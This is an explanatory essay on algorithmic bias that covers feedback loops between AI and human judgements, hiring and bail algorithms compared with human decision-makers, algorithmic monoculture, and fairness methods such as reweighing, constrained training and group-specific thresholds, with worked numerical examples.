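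The researchers then trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". When trained on correct answers, the same classifier was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. When the researchers changed 3% of the correct answers to a wrong "more sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 points. But when they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad".

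People's answers were only 63% accurate, so they fell between those extremes. When labels contain little information, a program can gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer, as with the cooking pictures. People supplied 3 of the program's 15 points of bias, and training added the other 12. The two sources interacted, because training would have added much less if people had been more accurate.

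Another 50 people first did the task alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials in six blocks, answering each trial before they saw the program's answer to it. The share of their own answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Because they answered first, they couldn't have been copying the program, and had instead learned its bias.

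The effect did not appear when people took the program's place. People who had studied the original answers then said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A further group said "more sad" 50.6% of the time before seeing these people's answers and 51.5% once it saw them, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is partly because the program's slant was stronger and partly because people trusted it more. Glickman and Sharot separated the two causes by misleading some participants about the source. In the last block, people who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3%, while people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6%. Participants also changed their answer after 33% of disagreements with the program when they knew it was an AI, but only 17% when they thought it was a person.

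Trusting a program is reasonable if it is accurate. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But participants believed that a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, though both had influenced them equally.

A test with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was closer to everyday life. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the change lasts. They also didn't train a new program on the altered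 judgements, so their experiments show each step of the loop but not whether the bias grows over repeated rounds.

### Recruiters with biased recommendations

An employer could complete the loop by training its next hiring model on recruiters' choices. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how biased those choices might be, with 528 people and 1,526 screening tasks.

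In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants, all men. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had similarly good résumés, and the fifth applicant was unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, basing the moderate level of bias on tests of three real language models and making the severe level as extreme as possible. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

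| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely biased against White applicants | 0% | 9.3% |

People followed the AI's bias in both directions, so the recommendations weren't simply an excuse to act on a prejudice they already had. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were affected. When the AI was severely biased against White applicants, their chance of favouring White applicants for high-status jobs fell by 44.6 points. Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand seemed to shift choices by up to 13 points towards applicants who didn't fit the job's stereotype, but none of the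 individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a biased system. The four good applicants were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. A recruiter who had to pass over a clearly better applicant might not follow the AI. AI also wrote the résumés, and the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes a co-author saying real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

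Recruiters often choose between similar applicants, and if they follow a biased model's recommendations, the employer's files would record the results as human decisions. A new model trained on those files would learn the earlier model's bias, while an auditor might blame the recruiters and recommend bias training. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring human involvement in these decisions doesn't address this problem. An employer could at least detect it by having some recruiters judge applicants without seeing the model's recommendations.

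### Models trained on model-written text

Biased text can also pass from one model to the next without changing anyone's beliefs. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot warned that repeated training on model outputs can reduce both fairness and the representation of minority groups. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested this effect on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

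The researchers first trained the model on 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five generations. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The researchers either kept training the same model or started again from the original model each time.

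After each generation, the model had to choose the right profession for real people from two options, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers subtracted the true positive rate for women from the rate for men. They combined the 28 differences into a single gap, in percentage points, by taking the square root of the average squared difference.

| Training text | Model trained | Gap after the first real biographies | Largest later gap | Final gap |
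|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | Same model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued from real openings | Same model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued from real openings | Restarted each time | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written after three examples | Same model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Written after three examples | Restarted each time | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The model had a gap of 10.3 before any training, and training on real biographies raised it to 13.2. A gap of that size probably reflects human writing. More training on real biographies didn't widen the gap, so the further growth came from the model-written text. Much of that growth exaggerated existing patterns. For instance, the model recognised female nurses more often than male nurses by 9 points after the real biographies, and by 30 points after two generations of biographies written from examples.

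Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting from the original model partly protects against the effect. This holds for the continued biographies, but for those written from examples, the restarted models ended with a much larger gap. The model with the small final gap of 13.5 had also fallen from 42% to 25% on a general knowledge test, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. It may have treated men and women more equally only because it had become worse overall.

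A developer could easily miss the widening gap. In the version with the largest gap, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text improved in every generation, perhaps because model-written text is easier to predict. General knowledge hardly changed in the first generation, even though the gap had already risen to 15.8. These results come from one small model and one dataset, and the gap often moved by several points between generations, so the pattern is more informative than any single figure.

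### When the gap need not grow

According to *Data Feedback Loops*, how much feedback amplifies a bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a model's training stories are women. If the model also makes 80% of its nurses women, it passes on the same share and its successors can too, so the stereotype persists without growing.

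However, developers often make a model favour its likelier outputs, which can have the same effect as raters' taste for familiar wording. At a temperature of 0.8, the exponent γ is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so if the model picks the nurse's gender in one step, the share of women rises from 80% to 85%. If the next model learns only from the first model's stories and uses the same temperature, the share rises to 90%, and repeating the process raises it to 94%. The temperature setting causes these increases, although the original imbalance came from stories people wrote.

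Fresh human text can stop the growth. If people write half of each generation's stories and still make 80% of the nurses women, the share of nurses in the training data who are women levels off at about 85%. With more human text, it would level off lower.

The amount of human text needed in practice is less clear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably deteriorate, and that even a small proportion of such data can cause deterioration. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced it. These findings concern models' general quality, which can change differently from the gap between groups. Human text also stops the gap from growing only if its writers haven't absorbed the models' bias, and Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up a model's bias within 300 trials.

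## Are algorithms more or less biased than the people they replace?

A biased algorithm can still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. To test whether they are, researchers need to have the algorithm and the people judge the same cases, know how those cases turned out, and measure disparity the same way for both. Most published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

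In many audits of hiring models, no recruiter assesses the same applicants, so the audit can't show whether the model is more or less biased than recruiters. Comparisons are also hard when outcomes are known only for some people, a problem called selective labels. For example, nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that this selection problem also makes it harder to measure discrimination by algorithms.

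The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, shows why it matters how bias is measured. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, while white reoffenders were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have been rated low risk. Yet *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) found that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races.

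Both findings can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups into a high-risk class, where 60% reoffend, and a low-risk class, where 20% do. If it rates 500 people in the first group as high risk, they include 200 of that group's 600 non-reoffenders, or 33%. If it rates 250 people in the second group as high risk, they include 100 of that group's 700 non-reoffenders, or 14%. A judge who only jails or releases people doesn't produce risk scores that can be checked this way, so a critic could easily hold the judge and the tool to different standards.

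### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) come closest to a fair comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied New York City judges, who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait in jail until trial. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Court records measure that outcome better than arrest records measure crime.

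The working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), used records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, based on the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of all defendants and 48.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk. Of those released from this highest-risk group, 56.3% failed to appear, compared with about 15% of all released defendants.

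The researchers first made a comparison that didn't need the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, used the model to choose which of them to jail, starting with the riskiest, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. On average, the stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Using the model, the same reduction could have been achieved by jailing an extra 6.3%. The judges therefore didn't just differ in how much risk they tolerated, but were often jailing the wrong people.

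In the second comparison, the model made every decision, so it also released people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. On this assumption, the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

That assumption is too generous if judges had good reasons that the records don't contain, such as having seen a gang tattoo. But the model still reduced failures by 14.4% under an extreme alternative assumption, that everyone it released beyond the most lenient judges' release rate would fail to appear.

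The table shows what would happen to the jail population's racial make-up if the model jailed as many people as the judges did.

| Who decides | Reduction in failures to appear | Black share of people jailed | Hispanic share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Model alone | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Model, keeping the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
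| Model, with equal release rates for all groups | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |

Without a rule on release rates, the model did slightly worse than the judges on this measure. When it had to release defendants at equal rates across races, it did much better and lost little of its advantage in predicting who would appear. But somebody has to choose that rule, and it means jailing people of different races at different levels of predicted risk. Shares also don't show how many people are affected. If a city used the model to jail far fewer people, far fewer Black defendants could be in jail even if their share stayed the same.

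The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Such a model should learn any bias that the judges share. It still did better than the judges, though its improvement over them was only about half that of the model that predicted risk. It probably did better because it left out the judges' inconsistency, such as reactions to a defendant's appearance or the effects of a bad mood. An algorithm can therefore copy human bias and still make fewer mistakes than the people it learned from.

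All these results are simulations that assume judges would do whatever the model recommended. A later study by Ashesh Rambachan more cautiously estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. That figure is a minimum, so the other 80% don't necessarily predict well.

### Ordinary people against COMPAS

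In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, who had little or no experience of criminal justice, at predicting reoffending. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and past offences. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65% (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*). Both sets of predictions also differed significantly between Black and white defendants, so replacing the software with these people would not have removed the disparity.

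The experiment made the task easier than it is in court. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and about half the defendants reoffended, so the overall rate was easy to guess. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. Under the original conditions, people again did about as well as COMPAS. But they did worse than COMPAS at predicting arrests for violent crime, which were rarer (11% of defendants). COMPAS was 89% accurate, while people were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it.

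Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also have been 89% accurate, so the result shows that people overestimated the risk, not that COMPAS was good at picking out violent offenders. Testing how well people and algorithms rank offenders by risk is more informative. In another dataset, the half of offenders whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half rated riskiest by LSI-R, an established risk assessment tool, included 74%.

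The harder version is more realistic because judges rarely get immediate feedback either, though they may do better than online volunteers. Lin and colleagues' results also concern accuracy rather than race, and a tool can rank people better overall but still make more of its mistakes about one group.

### Hiring tools

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models from different companies. They gave each model a vacancy and two invented career profiles and asked which candidate to call for interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly. All ten chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

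Bone and colleagues also tested each model before post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. Post-training increased the average penalty for older candidates by 3.6 points. In one model family where they could examine the stages separately, the change came from training on example answers.

Human employers show a different pattern on race. In a large experiment with invented résumés, big American companies called back applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. But the employers and the models judged different applicants for different jobs. The models were also small ones that anyone can download, and leading commercial models may behave differently.

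*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and two other universities presented in June, uses records of real applicants from pymetrics, a company that screens candidates with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

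For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a job from other people who had played the games. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. It rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and a recruiter was unlikely to look at those further.

American regulators' "four-fifths rule" flags a selection process for possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, so pymetrics passed.

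When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed for their group, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If every group had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone through. Combining all the positions had hidden the problem, because a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and White applicants for finance jobs can look balanced overall.

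The researchers accounted for the failures that would occur by chance when testing hundreds of positions. They could use data only from the minority of applicants who had stated their race, so they probably missed some affected positions. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Failing the rule can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

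The study can't show that the algorithms were worse than recruiters either, because nobody knows whom recruiters would have chosen from these applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, nevertheless states that the tools "increase racial bias". The 10.6% also isn't directly comparable with the result of the experiment on large companies, which found discrimination against Black names in 7% of positions. That experiment used equally good résumés, whereas pymetrics' applicants may have differed in ways relevant to the job.

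*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) more directly compares recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI system that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two, all on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and more human deliberation made the results fairer. This is evidence against assuming that software will be less biased than people, although a list that is fairer by gender may not be fairer by race or contain better candidates.

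In an older audit, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés. With the cut-off set so that about 35% passed, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. No recruiters scored the same résumés, so a company couldn't tell from these figures whether using the model would widen or narrow its own gaps.

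### Ten employers, one model

Comparing one recruiter with one model also leaves out what happens when many employers use the same model. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each with a 40% chance of rejecting them. If ten recruiters have different biases and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten employers use one model that always gives the applicant the same answer, that chance is 40%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so auditing one employer at a time would not reveal the difference.

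Models don't have to be identical to have this effect. Suppose 10% of applicants have an 85% chance of rejection by each of the ten models, and the rest have a 35% chance. The average rejection rate is still 40%, but about 2% of all applicants get ten rejections, nearly 200 times as many as with independent recruiters who treat everyone alike.

pymetrics shows a similar pattern. It had 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so many positions shared one. Very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, only about 3% would have had that result. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so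 this is about 21 people, but Bommasani and colleagues found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications.

They then checked the experiment that used invented résumés to test large companies, and found about as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised screening. I think the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the experimenters made the invented résumés equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, so recruiters would tend to reject some of the same people even without a shared tool.

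Applying more widely would help, but less than an applicant might expect. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 past applicants through 495 pymetrics models and found that every applicant received recommendations from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their earlier ones through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

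Bone and colleagues found that language models from different companies also agree. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Random, independent choices would have excluded only about 1%.

Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly what an employer wants, but the differences between groups came from bias. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The researchers had changed only names and graduation years, so qualifications could not explain that gap.

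*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared model must shut people out. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, and all of them use the same ranking and take the best candidate still available, the candidate ranked fiftieth gets a job once the first 49 have taken theirs. Ten people will be left without a job however the firms rank them, though a shared ranking determines which ten. This argument is weaker for a tool like pymetrics, which rejects applicants below a fixed score. An applicant below the cut-off still fails after better candidates have found jobs elsewhere, unless an employer lowers it.

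### Are algorithms easier to inspect and correct?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and other economists defend algorithms on the ground that people can inspect and correct them more easily than human decision-makers. For example, the simulation with 939 applicants produced over 460,000 decisions, which no group of recruiters could have made or repeated exactly. Nobody can rerun a judge's past cases with one prejudice removed, but the researchers in the bail study could change the release rule and calculate the effect on both failures to appear and racial shares.

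One reply is that companies keep their algorithms secret. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables in an undisclosed formula. Its maker, equivant, disputes a similar claim by Dressel and Farid that the tool uses 137 inputs. The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 are not predictors of risk. Outsiders evidently can't be sure which variables go into the calculation.

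pymetrics was unusually open, but the researchers still had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get its data. Rules that require audits don't necessarily help. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the city's example appears to combine data from different positions and employers, as pymetrics' own analysis had done. An audit like that could miss the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found. Meanwhile, public records allowed researchers to examine hundreds of thousands of judges' decisions. A person whose decisions are on record can be easier to study than an algorithm that a company won't let anyone test.

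A biased model can affect more people than a prejudiced recruiter at one company, because it affects applicants to every company that uses it. Scale also makes bias easier to correct. Changing the label in one company's health software removed most of the measured disparity without retraining thousands of doctors. But every client repeats the fault until someone finds it and the developer agrees to fix it.

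Most organisations leave the final decision to a person, who may not use the scores evenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, with or without an estimate of their risk. Seeing the estimate lowered the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. The estimates shifted the harsher treatment from affluent defendants to poorer ones, an effect that testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed.

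Recommendations can also change decisions without providing new information. Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%, though some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Albright's explanation is that judges expect a lenient recommendation to protect their reputations if a defendant they release is later arrested for a violent crime.

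People can also be influenced by an algorithm's bias without noticing it, as happened to the participants who worked with a biased algorithm on the moving-dots task. An overseer who doesn't notice the bias has no reason to override the algorithm.

Overriding a recommendation isn't always an improvement either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether overrides add useful information that the algorithm lacks or bring back human bias and error. The bail study gives some reason to expect bias and error, since judges did worse when they departed from their own usual pattern, but on the recruitment platform, more human deliberation made the lists fairer. A court or employer could check its own overrides by recording each recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any difference. It could then compare how often staff overrode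 the algorithm for each group and how those cases turned out.

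## Does it work best to correct the data, the training or the outputs?

A developer who finds a gap between groups can try to close it at three points. Preprocessing corrects the training data, inprocessing corrects the training procedure, and postprocessing corrects the outputs of a finished model. Researchers have proposed hundreds of such methods over the past 15 years, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025). A comparison of 11,000 models found no method that improved on the simplest one, which gives each group its own threshold. Many researchers had assumed that this method must be inferior and had set out to do better.

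### Reweighing the data

Reweighing, a preprocessing method that Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, leaves every record unchanged but makes some count more than others in training. The weight of a record depends only on the person's group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Seven were white, three were Hispanic, and six of the ten were promoted.

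| Group and label | People | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, promoted | 5 | 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.84 |
| White, not promoted | 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Hispanic, promoted | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic, not promoted | 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.6 |

Before weighting, 71% of the white firefighters and 33% of the Hispanic ones had a positive label. With the weights, the five promoted white firefighters count as 4.2 out of 7 and the one promoted Hispanic firefighter as 1.8 out of 3, which is 60% in both groups. Training then multiplies each person's error by their weight.

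A very simple model for the ten exam scores in the example promotes everybody above some score. Without weights, the rule with the fewest errors promotes the top three, who are all white. With weights, the rule with the lowest total error promotes the top eight, which means all three Hispanic firefighters (100%) and five of the seven white ones (71%). Reweighing equalises the selection rates in the training data, but the model's own rates may still differ.

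Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) raise the main objection to preprocessing in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They argue that preprocessing methods try to produce a single corrected dataset for use with every learning program, and that the resulting models can still be quite unfair. However, reweighing, a preprocessing method, takes little computation, works with any program that accepts weights, and doesn't require the organisation to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision.

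The formula's weights aren't necessarily the best ones. Saini and colleagues searched for better weights with a program that starts with random sets of weights between 0 and 2 and trains a model with each set. It keeps the sets that give the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, then mixes and alters them for the next round. In tests on eleven datasets, this search could find better trade-offs than the formula, most often when the aim was equal selection rates. But it has to train many models, so it takes much more computation than the formula.

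### Training under a constraint

Inprocessing makes fairness part of what the training program optimises. Agarwal and colleagues look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose gaps stay within a limit. They treat the search as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other sets fines for exceeding the limits. The first player tries to make

L = error + Σ λₖ × (excess over limit k)

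as small as possible, and the second tries to make it as large as possible. Here λₖ is the current fine for limit k, and the excess is negative if the classifier has room to spare.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and neither group's selection rate may differ from the overall rate by more than 2 percentage points. This sets four limits, an upper and a lower one for each group. The penalties for breaking them all start at a fifth of some maximum B, so they cancel out and the first classifier only minimises errors. It selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, which puts men 10 points above the overall rate of 40% and women 10 points below it. This breaks the men's upper limit and the women's lower limit by 8 points each, and leaves 12 points to spare on each of the other two.

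The program multiplies each excess by a fixed step size, adds the result to a running total θₖ, and sets the new fines:

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)).

With a step size of 10, the totals become 0.8 for the two broken limits and −1.2 for the others. The fines for the broken limits rise from 20% to 37% of B each, and the other two fall to 5% each. The program then trains a new classifier with these fines included in the penalty for each decision, so that selecting a man is penalized more and selecting a woman less. It repeats these steps until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The method is called exponentiated gradient, after the way it updates the fines.

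The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. If one classifier selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and another selects 40% of men and 50% of women, using the first for a randomly chosen third of applicants and the second for the rest gives both groups a selection rate of about 43%. But two identical applicants may get different answers.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error can get as close as the developer likes to the lowest possible within the limits, at least on the training data and for the chosen type of classifier. The developer needs to know people's groups during training but not afterwards. The method can enforce equal selection rates or equalised odds but not calibration, because calibration concerns people who receive the same prediction, and the classifier determines who those people are.

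### A threshold for each group

Along with equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues proposed a postprocessing method that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the score threshold for each group. An organisation can easily equalise selection rates this way by lowering one group's threshold until the rates match. Equalised odds is harder to achieve because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups, and lowering a threshold raises both.

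Suppose a lender's scores are more informative about group A than about group B. The best threshold for A approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, while the best threshold for B approves 70% and 20%. No threshold gives B rates as good as A's, so to satisfy equalised odds the lender has to make its decisions about A less accurate. It could match B's rates by randomly choosing 71% of the people in A to be judged by their scores, 13% to be approved and 16% to be rejected, but nobody in B would gain anything.

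Allowing a small gap makes the method less wasteful. If the lender accepts a difference of 5 points, group A can have rates of 75% and 15%, and the lender can follow the score for 86% of the group's members. If it accepts a large enough gap, it may not need a lottery.

The case for thresholds is mostly practical. They work with any model that produces scores, and choosing them takes little time. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that many companies can't change the data or the training because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or provides only its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues object that thresholds may not give the most accurate fair classifier, and that the organisation must know each person's group when it makes a decision.

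### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the first of those objections. They argue that earlier comparisons were misleading for two reasons. Researchers usually set thresholds to satisfy equalised odds exactly, while the competing methods left some gap and so lost less accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a different model, and a more accurate starting model can make a fairness method look better than it is.

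To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt used a relaxed form of equalised odds. For every pair of groups a and b, and for both values of the label y, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | group a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group b, Y = y) ≤ r,

where r is the largest gap allowed. Finding the best thresholds for a given r is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can usually solve here in a few seconds. They could therefore compare thresholds with any other method at the same size of gap.

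Cruz and Hardt address the second problem by "unprocessing" models. In an invented example, model A, trained in the ordinary way, is 82% accurate and has a gap of 30 points. Model B, trained under a fairness constraint, is 79% accurate and has a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both counts. To unprocess B, they choose the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring the gap. The result, B*, might be 81% accurate with a gap of 28 points. A and B* can now be compared on accuracy alone, and A has the better scores. Thresholds that reduce A's gap to 5 points should therefore leave it at least as accurate as B. Cruz and Hardt show the same pattern with two real models that predict income.

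The researchers used American census surveys to predict five things about a person: income, commuting time, public health insurance, employment, and whether they had moved house. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the groups were the four largest racial categories. They tested four ordinary kinds of model and 16 pairings of such models with a fairness method, including exponentiated gradient and two kinds of preprocessing. They trained each of the 20 with 50 different settings, which gave 1,000 models per task. Repeating all five tasks with only White and Black people and adding a medical survey brought the total to 11,000.

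For each task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate, and chose its thresholds for each size of gap, in steps of one percentage point. They made these choices on one part of the data and tested the results on another. In all 11 experiments, this single model with different thresholds matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Exponentiated gradient was among the best competing methods, but it took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model. One preprocessing method produced small gaps but greatly reduced accuracy.

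Hardt helped invent the winning method, but the code and the results for every model are public, so others can check them. Fairness methods may still be useful in training. In three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that in those cases the method had found better scores, possibly because it used more computing power, and that thresholds could then be set to meet the fairness criterion.

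Some of the experiments were also easy. With only two racial groups, even the most accurate models had gaps below 10 points in four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point in two of those. The experiments with four groups are better evidence, because the methods had larger gaps to close.

### When thresholds are enough

Theory gives a reason to expect this result. Suppose a model's score is each person's true probability of having a positive label, given their group and all their other features. Hardt and colleagues proved that, in that case, the most accurate decisions that satisfy equalised odds depend only on the score and the group. The score already contains everything the features reveal about the label, so a method that also uses the features can't do better. They also showed that if the score is close to the true probability, applying thresholds to it gives decisions close to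 the best possible. No real model has perfect scores, and *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) calls assuming perfect scores a strong assumption. Cruz and Hardt think good models of tabular data come close enough.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which thresholds fail badly. Suppose half of all people have label 1 and the rest have label 0. Their group, also 0 or 1, matches the label for 90% of them, and one other feature independently matches it for 80%. A model that answers only yes or no makes the fewest mistakes by looking at the group alone. Its answers then depend only on the group, so adjusting them afterwards can satisfy equalised odds only by ignoring them and being wrong half the time. A model that used only the other feature would satisfy equalised odds and be wrong 20% of the time.

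Thresholds fail here because the model's yes-or-no answer doesn't preserve the information from the other feature. If the model estimated probabilities instead, people in group 1 would score 97% or 69%, depending on the other feature, and people in group 0 would score 31% or 3%. With a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0, the system would apply the fair rule that the first model did not learn, which is to approve exactly the people for whom the other feature is positive.

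In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, estimating probabilities doesn't help. If the model is allowed only one feature, it will use group membership, and no threshold can recover information that the model never used. A bank that insists on a very short scorecard could have a mild form of this problem. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training, and suggest training under a constraint and then correcting the outputs with fresh data.

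Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. But they tested only tables of survey answers, not images or text, and they grouped people only by race and measured fairness only by equalised odds. They leave open whether error rates ought to be equal. An organisation that doesn't know people's groups also can't use their method, and its best alternative might well be inprocessing.

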